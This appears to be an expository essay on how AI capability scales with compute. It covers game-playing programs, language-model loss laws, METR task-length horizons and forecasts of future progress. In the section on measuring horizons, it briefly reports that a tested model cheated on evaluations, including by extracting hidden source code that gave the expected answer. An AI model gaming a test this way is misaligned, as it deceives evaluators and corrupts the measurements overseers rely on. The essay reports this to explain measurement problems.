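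In these units, compute looks far more productive. Doubling it raises an evenly matched program's expected score from 50% to 60%. Doubling the odds takes about 3.1 times the compute, whereas an exponent of 0.05 would require a million times as much. With compute growing 38% a year, the odds against a fixed opponent improve by about 22% a year. The same history is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, so whether a logarithm or a power law describes progress in these two games depends on the choice of unit.

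The same relation appears in controlled experiments, where there is no historical trend to confound it. Neumann and Gros trained hundreds of programs to play Connect Four and Pentago, another game of lining up pieces. They used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself, and varied the network's size and the amount of training while keeping most other settings fixed. Ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute until the programs approached perfect play. Up to that point, the odds of beating a given opponent grew as training compute to the power of 0.55 in both games.

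Jones did a similar experiment with Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and found that playing strength rose by about 500 Elo points with each tenfold increase in compute, an exponent of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros could not explain why compute helps so much more in Hex. One possibility they mention is that Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider.

Jones noticed that the Hex results resemble a simple lottery in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins two thirds of the time, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. A Hex program may in effect draw on a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, but Jones treats the resemblance as possibly a coincidence. The similarity between 0.55 and the chess figure of 0.6 may also be a coincidence, because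 the experiments varied the compute used in training, while the chess data measure how fast a program searches during a game.

### Did compute cause the gains?

Besides experiments such as NOAA's trial runs, Thompson and colleagues cite spending as evidence that more compute helped. The owners of these systems spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, when they could have replaced old machines with equally powerful new ones and kept the savings. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Thompson also says that NOAA's forecasts improved sharply when it installed a much bigger computer all at once.

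The year-to-year changes support this only partly. For three-day forecasts, changes in compute account for 37% of the variation in changes in error. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, they account for 8% or less, and the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated gain from a tenfold increase in compute also shrinks in most fields when Thompson and colleagues compare changes instead of levels. It falls from 43 percentage points to 22 in oil and from 242 Elo points to 93 in chess. The standard error for chess is 55, so the true effect there could be zero. The estimate for Go holds up best, at 209 Elo points.

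Spending is also evidence of what buyers believed, and they could have been wrong. Thompson and colleagues concede that the argument is weaker for chess after 1997, when machines became cheaper and their owners had less reason to check that extra compute was worth the money.

Holding the method fixed and changing only the compute is a more direct test. Rosetta@home, which predicts protein shapes on thousands of volunteers' computers, did this by calculating more candidate shapes for each protein. On the hardest proteins, the regression table shows that ten times the compute added 0.3 points on the 100-point scale. Historically, a tenfold increase in compute came with a gain of 6.7 points on the same class of problem, more than twenty times as much. Most of the historical gain must have come from new methods, or from new methods and more compute together.

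*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, on good home computers from each year. The newer computer was about eight times as fast. Faster hardware explained 30–50% of the improvement in Elo and better programming explained the other 50–70%, compared with 88% and 12% in the historical regression. The same post finds that a given program gains fewer Elo points from each successive doubling of compute. If so, the straight-line trend over six decades of chess history may combine the results of many programs, each of which would have levelled off if nobody had replaced it with one that made better use of fast hardware.

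Part of this disagreement is about what to count. Thompson and colleagues include in compute's share the algorithmic changes needed to exploit it. Thompson told MIT News that weather forecasters constantly redesign their algorithms to use 10 or 100 times more compute, rather than just running an old program on a faster computer. Counting this way is reasonable for describing how a field advances, but it is a poor guide to what a bigger machine would do for an existing program, and the protein experiment suggests that the difference can be very large. The 88% figure for chess is therefore not the share of progress that better hardware alone would have produced.

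### What the machines cost

Official price indexes differed greatly from the costs of real chess and Go systems, so Thompson and colleagues built their own from reported system costs. They give a rate of 51% a year for chess, close to the 48% they cite for Moore's law, and 117% for Go, where programs moved to graphics chips. These figures make sense only as yearly growth in compute per dollar, though they describe them as falls in cost, because a price cannot fall by more than 100%.

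On that reading, the price of compute fell faster than programs' use of it grew. Dividing 1.38 by 1.51 for chess and 1.95 by 2.17 for Go implies that spending fell by about 10% a year in both games. But these are long-run averages, and actual spending came in bursts.

The cost of chess machines peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov. It used 480 specialised processors and examined 200 million positions per second. Costs then fell because developers had met the goal that justified the expense and came to prefer cheaper systems. Better programs also reduced the hardware needed. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on a single ordinary computer from 1994. Programs can still gain Elo points, but Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion.

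The computing power used to play Go peaked twice, in 2008 and 2016. In 2008, the developers of a program called MoGo ran it on supercomputers, hoping that a new search method would let it beat a professional on a full-sized board. In 2016, AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, with 75 times as many processors, each about 100 times as powerful. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of the increase came from using more processors.

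The fitted slopes also imply that gaining another 100 Elo points requires 10^(100/242), or 2.6, times as much compute in chess, and almost the same multiple in Go. If compute per dollar grows 51% a year, a chess developer with a fixed hardware budget can afford the next 100 points after 2.3 years. At the 117% growth rate for Go, it takes 1.2 years.

How the cost of gaining 100 rating points changes over time depends on the starting rating. Going from 2,400 to 2,500 takes the same amount of compute in any year, so in chess it gets about a third cheaper annually. For the strongest program of the day, gaining 100 points costs an additional 1.6 times the price of its current machine, so the cost peaked around 1997, when the machines were most expensive.

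This progress depends on compute getting cheaper. If prices stayed flat, ten more years of chess progress at the historical pace would add 376 points and require a machine costing 36 times as much. Ten more years of Go progress at its historical pace would add 840 points and require a machine costing about 2,600 times as much.

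## Language-model loss: a small exponent and what it buys

Historical records mix the effect of more compute with that of better methods. Researchers can separate the two by training many language models the same way and varying only their size and the amount of training text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.69 means a typical probability of 50%, and 1.92 means about 15%.

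### The law and its floor

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They found that the loss L falls as a power of training compute:

L = (C_c/C)^0.050

where C_c is a constant. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude. They saw no sign of the curve flattening, but expected it to flatten before the loss reached zero.

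It has to flatten because even a perfect model cannot know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore fitted a law with a floor to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which the team estimated at 1.69. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built to test its findings.

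Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C = 6ND. For a given C, the loss is lowest when shifting compute between model size and data no longer helps, which happens when a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b. Both terms then shrink as the same power of compute:

L = E + K·C^(−α), with α = a·b/(a + b)

The original values, a = 0.339 and b = 0.285, give α = 0.155. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit has a floor of 1.82 and implies α = 0.178.

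The exponents 0.05 and 0.155 are compatible because the first describes the whole loss and the second describes only the excess above the floor. One per cent more compute lowers the excess by about 0.155 per cent, and lowers the whole loss by that percentage times the excess's share of it. When the share is a third, the whole loss falls by about 0.05 per cent, which matches the smaller exponent.

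*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later estimates and adds new ones from models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. It also fits curves to points read off a graph in OpenAI's GPT-4 report. The last column of the table is 2^(1/α).

| Estimate | What shrinks | Exponent | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original law, 2020 | Whole loss | 0.050 | 1,000,000 times |
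| Chinchilla, 2022 | Loss above 1.69 | 0.155 | 88 times |
| Chinchilla, refitted in 2024 | Loss above 1.82 | 0.178 | 49 times |
| GPT-4 graph | Loss above 0.92 | 0.120 | 320 times |
| New models, 2026, no floor | Whole loss | 0.043 | 10,000,000 times |
| New models, 2026, with floor | Loss above 0.98 | 0.065 | 43,000 times |

The floors differ partly because the models predict different kinds of text and their losses are measured in different units. The floor is also hard to estimate because nobody has trained a model whose loss is close to it. In one test on the 2026 models, changing the maximum floor allowed in the fit moved the exponent from 0.048 to 0.074. A law with two terms, one shrinking quickly and one slowly, fits the same data very closely with a floor of only 0.1. Its slow term has an exponent of about 0.03, so halving that term would take about 10 billion times the compute.

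Long extrapolations are correspondingly uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for the same loss. Some of this difference comes from imperfect fitting programs, but better programs would not remove all of it. In an artificial example, two nearly optimal fits still differed 75-fold.

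When the loss has a floor, halving the whole loss may be impossible. For the Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original formula gives a loss of 1.92, only 0.23 above the floor. Using 88 times the compute would halve that excess but lower the whole loss by only 6%.

### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), argues that the laws that inspired the investment in AI describe very poor returns. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so with an exponent of 0.050, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable.

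Ord notes that training compute grew about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each step would lower the whole loss by 19% under the 2020 law, or remove 48% of the excess loss under the Chinchilla law. Users noticed a clear improvement each time, but in most fields people would expect that from 70 times the resources.

Under the Chinchilla law, total loss bends away from the straight line that a power law makes on logarithmic axes, and Ord says this makes matters worse. But the bend comes from the loss floor. The loss above the floor follows a power law with three times the original exponent.

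Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reject this defence. They point out that the floor makes up a growing share of the loss, so the effective exponent of the whole loss keeps falling. For Chinchilla it would be 0.155 times 12%, or about 0.02. They call such returns unsustainable. But the effective exponent also approaches zero as a model nears perfect prediction, so a small value doesn't distinguish a failing method from a nearly finished task.

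Succi and his co-authors also describe a theory of why the exponents are small. Suppose d independent coordinates describe the data, and a model with N parameters divides this d-dimensional space into N cells. Each cell has sides proportional to N^(−1/d). If the model uses a straight-line approximation inside each cell, its error is proportional to the square of the side length, and its squared error to the fourth power, or N^(−4/d). With d around 100, the exponent for model size is about 0.04, and rougher data would make it smaller.

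Ord also assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a constant factor without changing the exponent. The 2026 experiments support this for optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, since five of them had almost identical exponents. But Fogelson and colleagues cite *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* as evidence that much algorithmic progress helps more at larger scale, which raises the exponent.

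Ord argues that the paradox is resolved because AI companies started with budgets small enough to multiply thousands of times, and because profits may rise much faster than accuracy. The returns are also predictable, so investors can plan around them even though they are poor. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute.

### From errors per step to length of task

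A common reply to the paradox is that loss is the wrong measure. The post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* argues that most economic value lies in tasks with many steps, where small gains in accuracy accumulate.

As in the earlier example of a task with n steps, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks step by step) that makes an error at each step with probability ε has an even chance of completing about 0.69/ε steps, or 69 at an error rate of 1% and 138 at 0.5%. For any required success rate s, the number of steps is

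n = ln s/ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln s/ε

Fogelson and colleagues credit this argument to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). For 99% success, the same two error rates allow only one and two steps, respectively.

Task length rises with compute by the same exponent by which the error rate falls. If errors per step shrink like the excess loss in the Chinchilla law, doubling the task length from 69 steps to 138 takes 88 times as much compute. With an exponent of 0.05, it takes a million times as much. Measuring task length instead of error therefore doesn't change Ord's arithmetic, because his measure of accuracy, one divided by the loss, already behaves like task length. The reply is about the value of the improvement. Halving a 1% error rate sounds minor, but an agent that can work twice as long unaided may be worth a lot more.

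The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent cannot recover from them. Neither is generally true, and each matters:

- If the agent notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, a 1% error rate acts like 0.1%, and the agent manages 693 steps instead of 69 with no change in its accuracy per step.
- If errors cluster, with a 2% rate on half of all tasks and none on the other half, the average is still 1% per step. But the agent now succeeds on more than half of tasks of any length.
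- If errors become more likely as the work piles up, so that the chance at step i is c·i, the expected number of errors over n steps is about c·n²/2. Setting this to 0.69 gives n ≈ √(1.39/c). Halving every error rate then lengthens the task by only 41%, and the exponent drops to α/2.

Loss is also only loosely linked to errors. Fogelson and colleagues describe an idealised model in which the excess loss is the chance of getting a token wrong. Under that model, Chinchilla's excess of 0.23 would give it only about an even chance of producing three correct tokens in a row, yet models of that size can write whole paragraphs. Most of the excess must therefore come from failing to predict which acceptable wording a particular author chose, and harmful errors may not fall at the same rate.

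The post originally claimed that success over k steps rises exponentially with accuracy. A commenter, nostalgebraist, corrected this. If x is the accuracy per step, success over k steps is x^k, which for a fixed k is a polynomial in x. Success declines exponentially with the number of steps. Near perfect accuracy, x^k is close to the exponential e^(−k(1 − x)). For 100 steps, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% lifts success from 37% to 61%, a factor of 1.65. The next half point multiplies success by about the same factor and brings it to 100%, where growth stops.

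The feasible length is 34 steps at 98% accuracy and 69 at 99%, and it grows without bound as accuracy approaches 100%. It rises exponentially over time only if the error rate falls exponentially.

### Loss and ability in OpenAI's models

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a common measure of AI progress, in an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's measurements, made on private code kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. With an exponent of 0.05, this fall of only 23% would require about 200 times the compute.

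Lower loss caused only part of the improvement. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index kept by the AI company Anthropic. The difference arose in later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that capability among freely downloadable reasoning models with the same loss rises about half as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A law for loss alone therefore leaves out a large part of recent progress.

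### One trend, two gaps

Fogelson and colleagues use a single trend to illustrate their comparison of a growing budget with a fixed one. They take the length of task that frontier AI agents complete with 50% success, and assume it doubles every seven months.

In their example, one developer triples its investment in compute every year and the other keeps its budget constant. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.36-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. Effective compute, which includes the gains from better methods, grows 11.4-fold a year for the first developer and 3.8-fold for the second. The second therefore moves along the same trend at 55% of the speed (ln 3.8/ln 11.4). The two developers start level in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The formulas give the following figures, which are illustrations, not forecasts.

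| Years | Task length, growing budget | Task length, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, growing budget | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 12 | 154,000 hours | 250 hours | over 99.9% | 99% |

The gap in task length between the two developers keeps widening, but the gap in their success rates on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points after three and a half years and then closes. With the Chinchilla exponent, the gap between their excess losses would also peak after about three and a half years, at 22% of the starting excess, and then shrink.

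For measures without a ceiling, Fogelson and colleagues prove that, if growth is regular enough, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than ln(ln C), which few measures do. If the measure is ln(ln C) itself, the gap settles at a constant. ln C grows in proportion to time for both developers, so the ratio between their values of ln C approaches a fixed number, and the gap is the logarithm of that ratio.

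A gap between models can matter for a long time even as it closes, because a tiny lead is enough in a contest where the best model wins everything.

### Lu's efficiency doublings

The loss law states how much compute a given loss requires, but not when that compute will be available. Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, adds time to the law, with the same constant supply of electrical power as in Lu's 2026 paper. If efficiency, the compute obtained per unit of energy, doubles γ times a year, adding up the compute from year to year gives

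C(t) = C0·(1 + (2^(γt) − 1)/(γ·ln 2))

where C0 is one year's compute at the starting efficiency. Putting this into a power law for the loss gives

L(t)/L0 = (1 + (2^(γt) − 1)/(γ·ln 2))^(−α)

After several doublings, the right-hand side shrinks almost in proportion to 2^(−αγt), so the loss falls by a nearly constant percentage each year. Without efficiency gains, the expression becomes (1 + t)^(−α), and each further percentage-point reduction takes longer than the last.

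In Lu's main example, α = 0.048, and the loss reaches 68% of its starting value at about 3,100 times the initial compute.

| Efficiency doublings per year | Years needed |
|---|---|
| None | 3,100 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 14 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |

Moore's law corresponds to 0.5 doublings a year. In the later paper, Lu cites 0.75 doublings a year (one every 16 months) for the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms between 2012 and 2019.

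Lu's conclusion that continued scaling requires repeated efficiency doublings depends on the assumption that power stays constant. Growing budgets could also sustain scaling, for as long as someone will pay for them. The equation also assumes that each model builds on all the compute spent before it. If every model started from scratch and trained for one year, a developer with constant power and efficiency would make no progress, even over 3,100 years. With regular efficiency doublings, the long-run pace would be the same whether models started from scratch or built on earlier compute.

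The 2025 equation also has no floor. Applied to Chinchilla's loss of 1.92, the 68% target would be 1.31, well below the estimated minimum of 1.69. Lu's later version avoids this by applying the same formula to the excess alone:

(L(t) − E)/(L0 − E) = (1 + (2^(γt) − 1)/(γ·ln 2))^(−α)

In the long run, the excess halves every 1/(α·γ) years. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, that is about 13 years at the pace of Moore's law and a little over three years if efficiency doubles twice a year.

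## The length of tasks AI agents can do

The last section derived feasible task length from an assumed error rate per step. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit, measures task length directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled humans typically need for tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute behind the models also grew exponentially.

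### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success p to the human time t:

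ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log2 t

Here a reflects the agent's ability, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). At p = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/b). If b is the same for every agent, this factor is constant, so both horizons grow at the same rate and follow the same exponent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. On 11 of 12 measures, curves with a common b predicted held-out results better than curves with a separate b for each agent.

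A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. Its errors cluster by task, unlike the independent errors in the step formula.

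The human times are also for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An employee who knows the code would often need less time.

### The trend up to November 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) released an enlarged set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The estimated doubling time over the whole period stayed almost the same, at 196.5 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), published in August 2025, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

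METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks are that long, so a few successes or failures change the estimate a lot. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on which attempts METR counted as cheating and how it scored them.

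METR updated its measurements again in November, using tasks that take humans far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. The horizon of frontier models doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original seven-month doubling time.

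Most human completion times in the new set are estimates rather than measurements. METR also added a few tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on those. When METR asked the models to design evaluations it could use in its own research, none of the designs was good enough, though the best, from Claude Opus 5.5, came close.

### How much the measurement errors matter

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the level of the trend more than its slope. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves, and so does the constant k in P = k·C^α, but the doubling time and the exponent α stay the same.

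*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests the trend by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people changes the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested, the longest tasks would look too short relative to the others, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate.

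Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve, rather than a straight line, to the relation between a task's difficulty for an AI and the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An exponent estimated from models whose horizons fall in the easy range would be too high for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

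Horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's trend suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of that trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google, including data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% reliability, the horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

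A constant gap would leave the exponent unchanged, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. Four months is a short period, and staff may give better models messier work. Still, an exponent for tasks that a program can score may be too high for research in general. In follow-up studies, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels, and much worse results when people judged the work as a whole.

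### Reducing training and research to one input

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill and colleagues treat the horizon P as a function of effective compute:

P = F(A·C)

C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for algorithmic progress. If A doubles, the same training run achieves what previously took twice the compute. Near any point, a one per cent rise in A·C raises P by some percentage α, so

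g_P = α·(g_C + g_A)

Algorithmic progress has a price too, because researchers test their ideas by training models. Let E be the compute spent on experiments (in the last section, E was the floor of the loss). Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much more research gets done with more experimental compute. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

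g_A ∝ E^λ/A^β

If E^λ grows faster than A^β, this rate rises, and algorithms start to catch up. If E^λ grows more slowly, the rate falls. It settles where the two grow equally fast, which means λ·g_E = β·g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β)·g_E

With compute growing as quickly as it has, the settling takes months rather than decades. Now suppose training and experiments each take a constant share of total research compute. Then both grow at the same rate g_C, and the two inputs collapse into one:

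g_P = α·(1 + λ/β)·g_C

Whitfill and colleagues estimate α at about 0.454 and take λ/β ≈ 0.95 from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The combined exponent is 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89.

| | Algorithms held fixed | Including the algorithmic progress that compute pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0.454 | 0.89 |
| Compute needed to double the horizon | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Doubling time if compute grows 3.8-fold a year | 14 months | 7 months |

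A developer who only runs an existing method on a larger cluster gets the smaller exponent. The larger exponent applies when experiments also scale up and researchers have had time to use the results to develop better methods.

The last row can also be checked against the historical growth in compute. A seven-month doubling time is a growth rate of 0.693/0.583, or 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.89 gives a growth rate of 1.34 for compute, or a factor of 3.8 a year. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute actually grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year.

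This agreement is partly luck, because the inputs are so uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from the growth in horizons and training compute that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

The model predicts that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the horizon. A spending freeze also slows the horizon's growth more in this model than in the example by Fogelson and colleagues, where methods improve 2.8-fold a year regardless of budget. In their example, a developer with a fixed budget gets 1.36 times as much compute each year, and its horizon doubles about every 13 months. With the same growth in compute, the horizon in the model here would double every two and a half years. The two results can both hold, because a single developer can copy methods that others pay to discover, whereas an entire industry has no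 one else to copy from.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues first use the trends to argue for a power law. If P, C and A all grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, then α must have been constant, and a function with constant α is a power law. This alone is weak evidence, since any two steady exponential trends fit a power law. The claim that compute caused the growth comes from the model's assumptions.

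The comparison within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families is therefore the important evidence. It uses 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a line for each combination of family and benchmark, with the same slope for every line but separate starting levels. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for the starting levels (R² = 0.906).

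Returns flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, perhaps partly because the ratio of training data to model size varied within the Llama family. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla law to predict each model's loss, and then to calculate the least compute needed to reach that loss with the best balance of model size and data. The R² rose to 0.949 with this adjusted measure of compute.

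A curve that allows α to fall as compute grows fitted slightly better still, at 0.972. An extra parameter always improves the fit, so this neither proves nor rules out that returns are flattening. The 30 points also amount to fewer than 30 independent observations, because each model appears on several benchmarks. Only the horizons for Llama came directly from METR's tasks, and they were measured less carefully than METR's usually are.

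### How far algorithmic gains depend on scale

The ratio of 0.95 implies that ten times the experimental compute eventually makes algorithms about nine times as efficient. In this model, discovering a method takes compute, but the method then helps large and small training runs equally.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that the benefit also depends on the size of the training run. Its small-scale tests and survey of the literature account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. With gains that grow with scale included, the total is nearly 7,000-fold. Most of that comes from replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The paper found that the gains from most other innovations depend little on scale, which agrees with the 2026 experiments on optimisers.

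If a method helps more in larger runs, A and C are not separate factors, and α should differ between designs. Llama and Qwen have similar slopes, which is consistent with A and C being separate. But both are transformers from 2024, so comparing them cannot detect the kind of change that mattered most. Where gains depend on scale, a developer with a fixed budget benefits less from copying its rivals.

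### Forecasts under OpenAI's projection

Whitfill and colleagues needed only the ratio of the past growth rates of compute and the horizon for their forecasts. They estimated OpenAI's research spending from 2018 to 2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's figures, then converted dollars into operations, which required guesses about chips, prices and how fully OpenAI used its hardware. In these data, compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate, which implies a combined exponent of about 1 instead of 0.89.

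The forecasts use OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025, and assume that compute per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and then slows. After 2030, the forecasts assume that growth stays at the 2029–2030 rate.

With the slowdown in compute growth, the horizon at 50% reliability reaches one month of human work in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches one month seven years late. Milestones for longer tasks or higher reliability are delayed more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. For example, if the growth rate halves, a milestone that was one year away arrives one year late, and one that was five years away arrives five years late.

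The delays are much longer if returns are flattening. With the curve that lets α fall, the one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two. The main forecasts therefore understate the delay if returns are flattening and overstate it if they are rising.

### What has happened since

Most of the projected slowdown is still in the future, so the events of 2026 cannot test it. They do show that the horizon has not grown at a constant rate. If GPT-5's horizon had doubled every seven months from August 2025, the frontier would have been about 10 hours in November 2026 and would have reached a 40-hour week around January 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours more than a year before that date, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach one month of work in about seven more months, in mid-2027.

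The next table shows how fast compute would have to grow to produce each doubling time with the combined exponent of 0.89.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Yearly growth of horizon | Yearly growth of compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trend, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 3.8-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, all models | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 4.3-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 8.9-fold |
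| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 14-fold |

Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, which would give task length a doubling time of nearly six months. Something else must explain much of the recent pace, unless the measurements exaggerate it.

One candidate is reinforcement learning. Developers started with little of it and scaled it up quickly, so the compute used for it could grow much faster than their total compute for a while. This boost should fade once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total. Using more compute each time an agent runs can also increase the length of tasks it can do, but C does not include that compute.

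### Human and artificial researchers

The model also leaves out labour. Whitfill and colleagues add it in an appendix by replacing E^λ with (E^(1−w)·L^w)^λ, where L is research labour and w is its share. The growth rate of algorithms then settles at

g_A = (λ/β)·[(1 − w)·g_E + w·g_L]

They use w ≈ 0.67 and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI. With these values, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so they conclude that labour makes little difference. But the values fit the past less well. With compute growing 3.8-fold a year, the values imply that algorithms improve only twofold a year and that the horizon doubles every nine months instead of seven.

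The conclusion also assumes that people do the research. AI systems now do much of it, and their contribution can grow far faster than a company's staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this speeds up one developer. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

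Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The main public measure is an internal capability index, and the size of a step on such an index depends on how its makers defined it.

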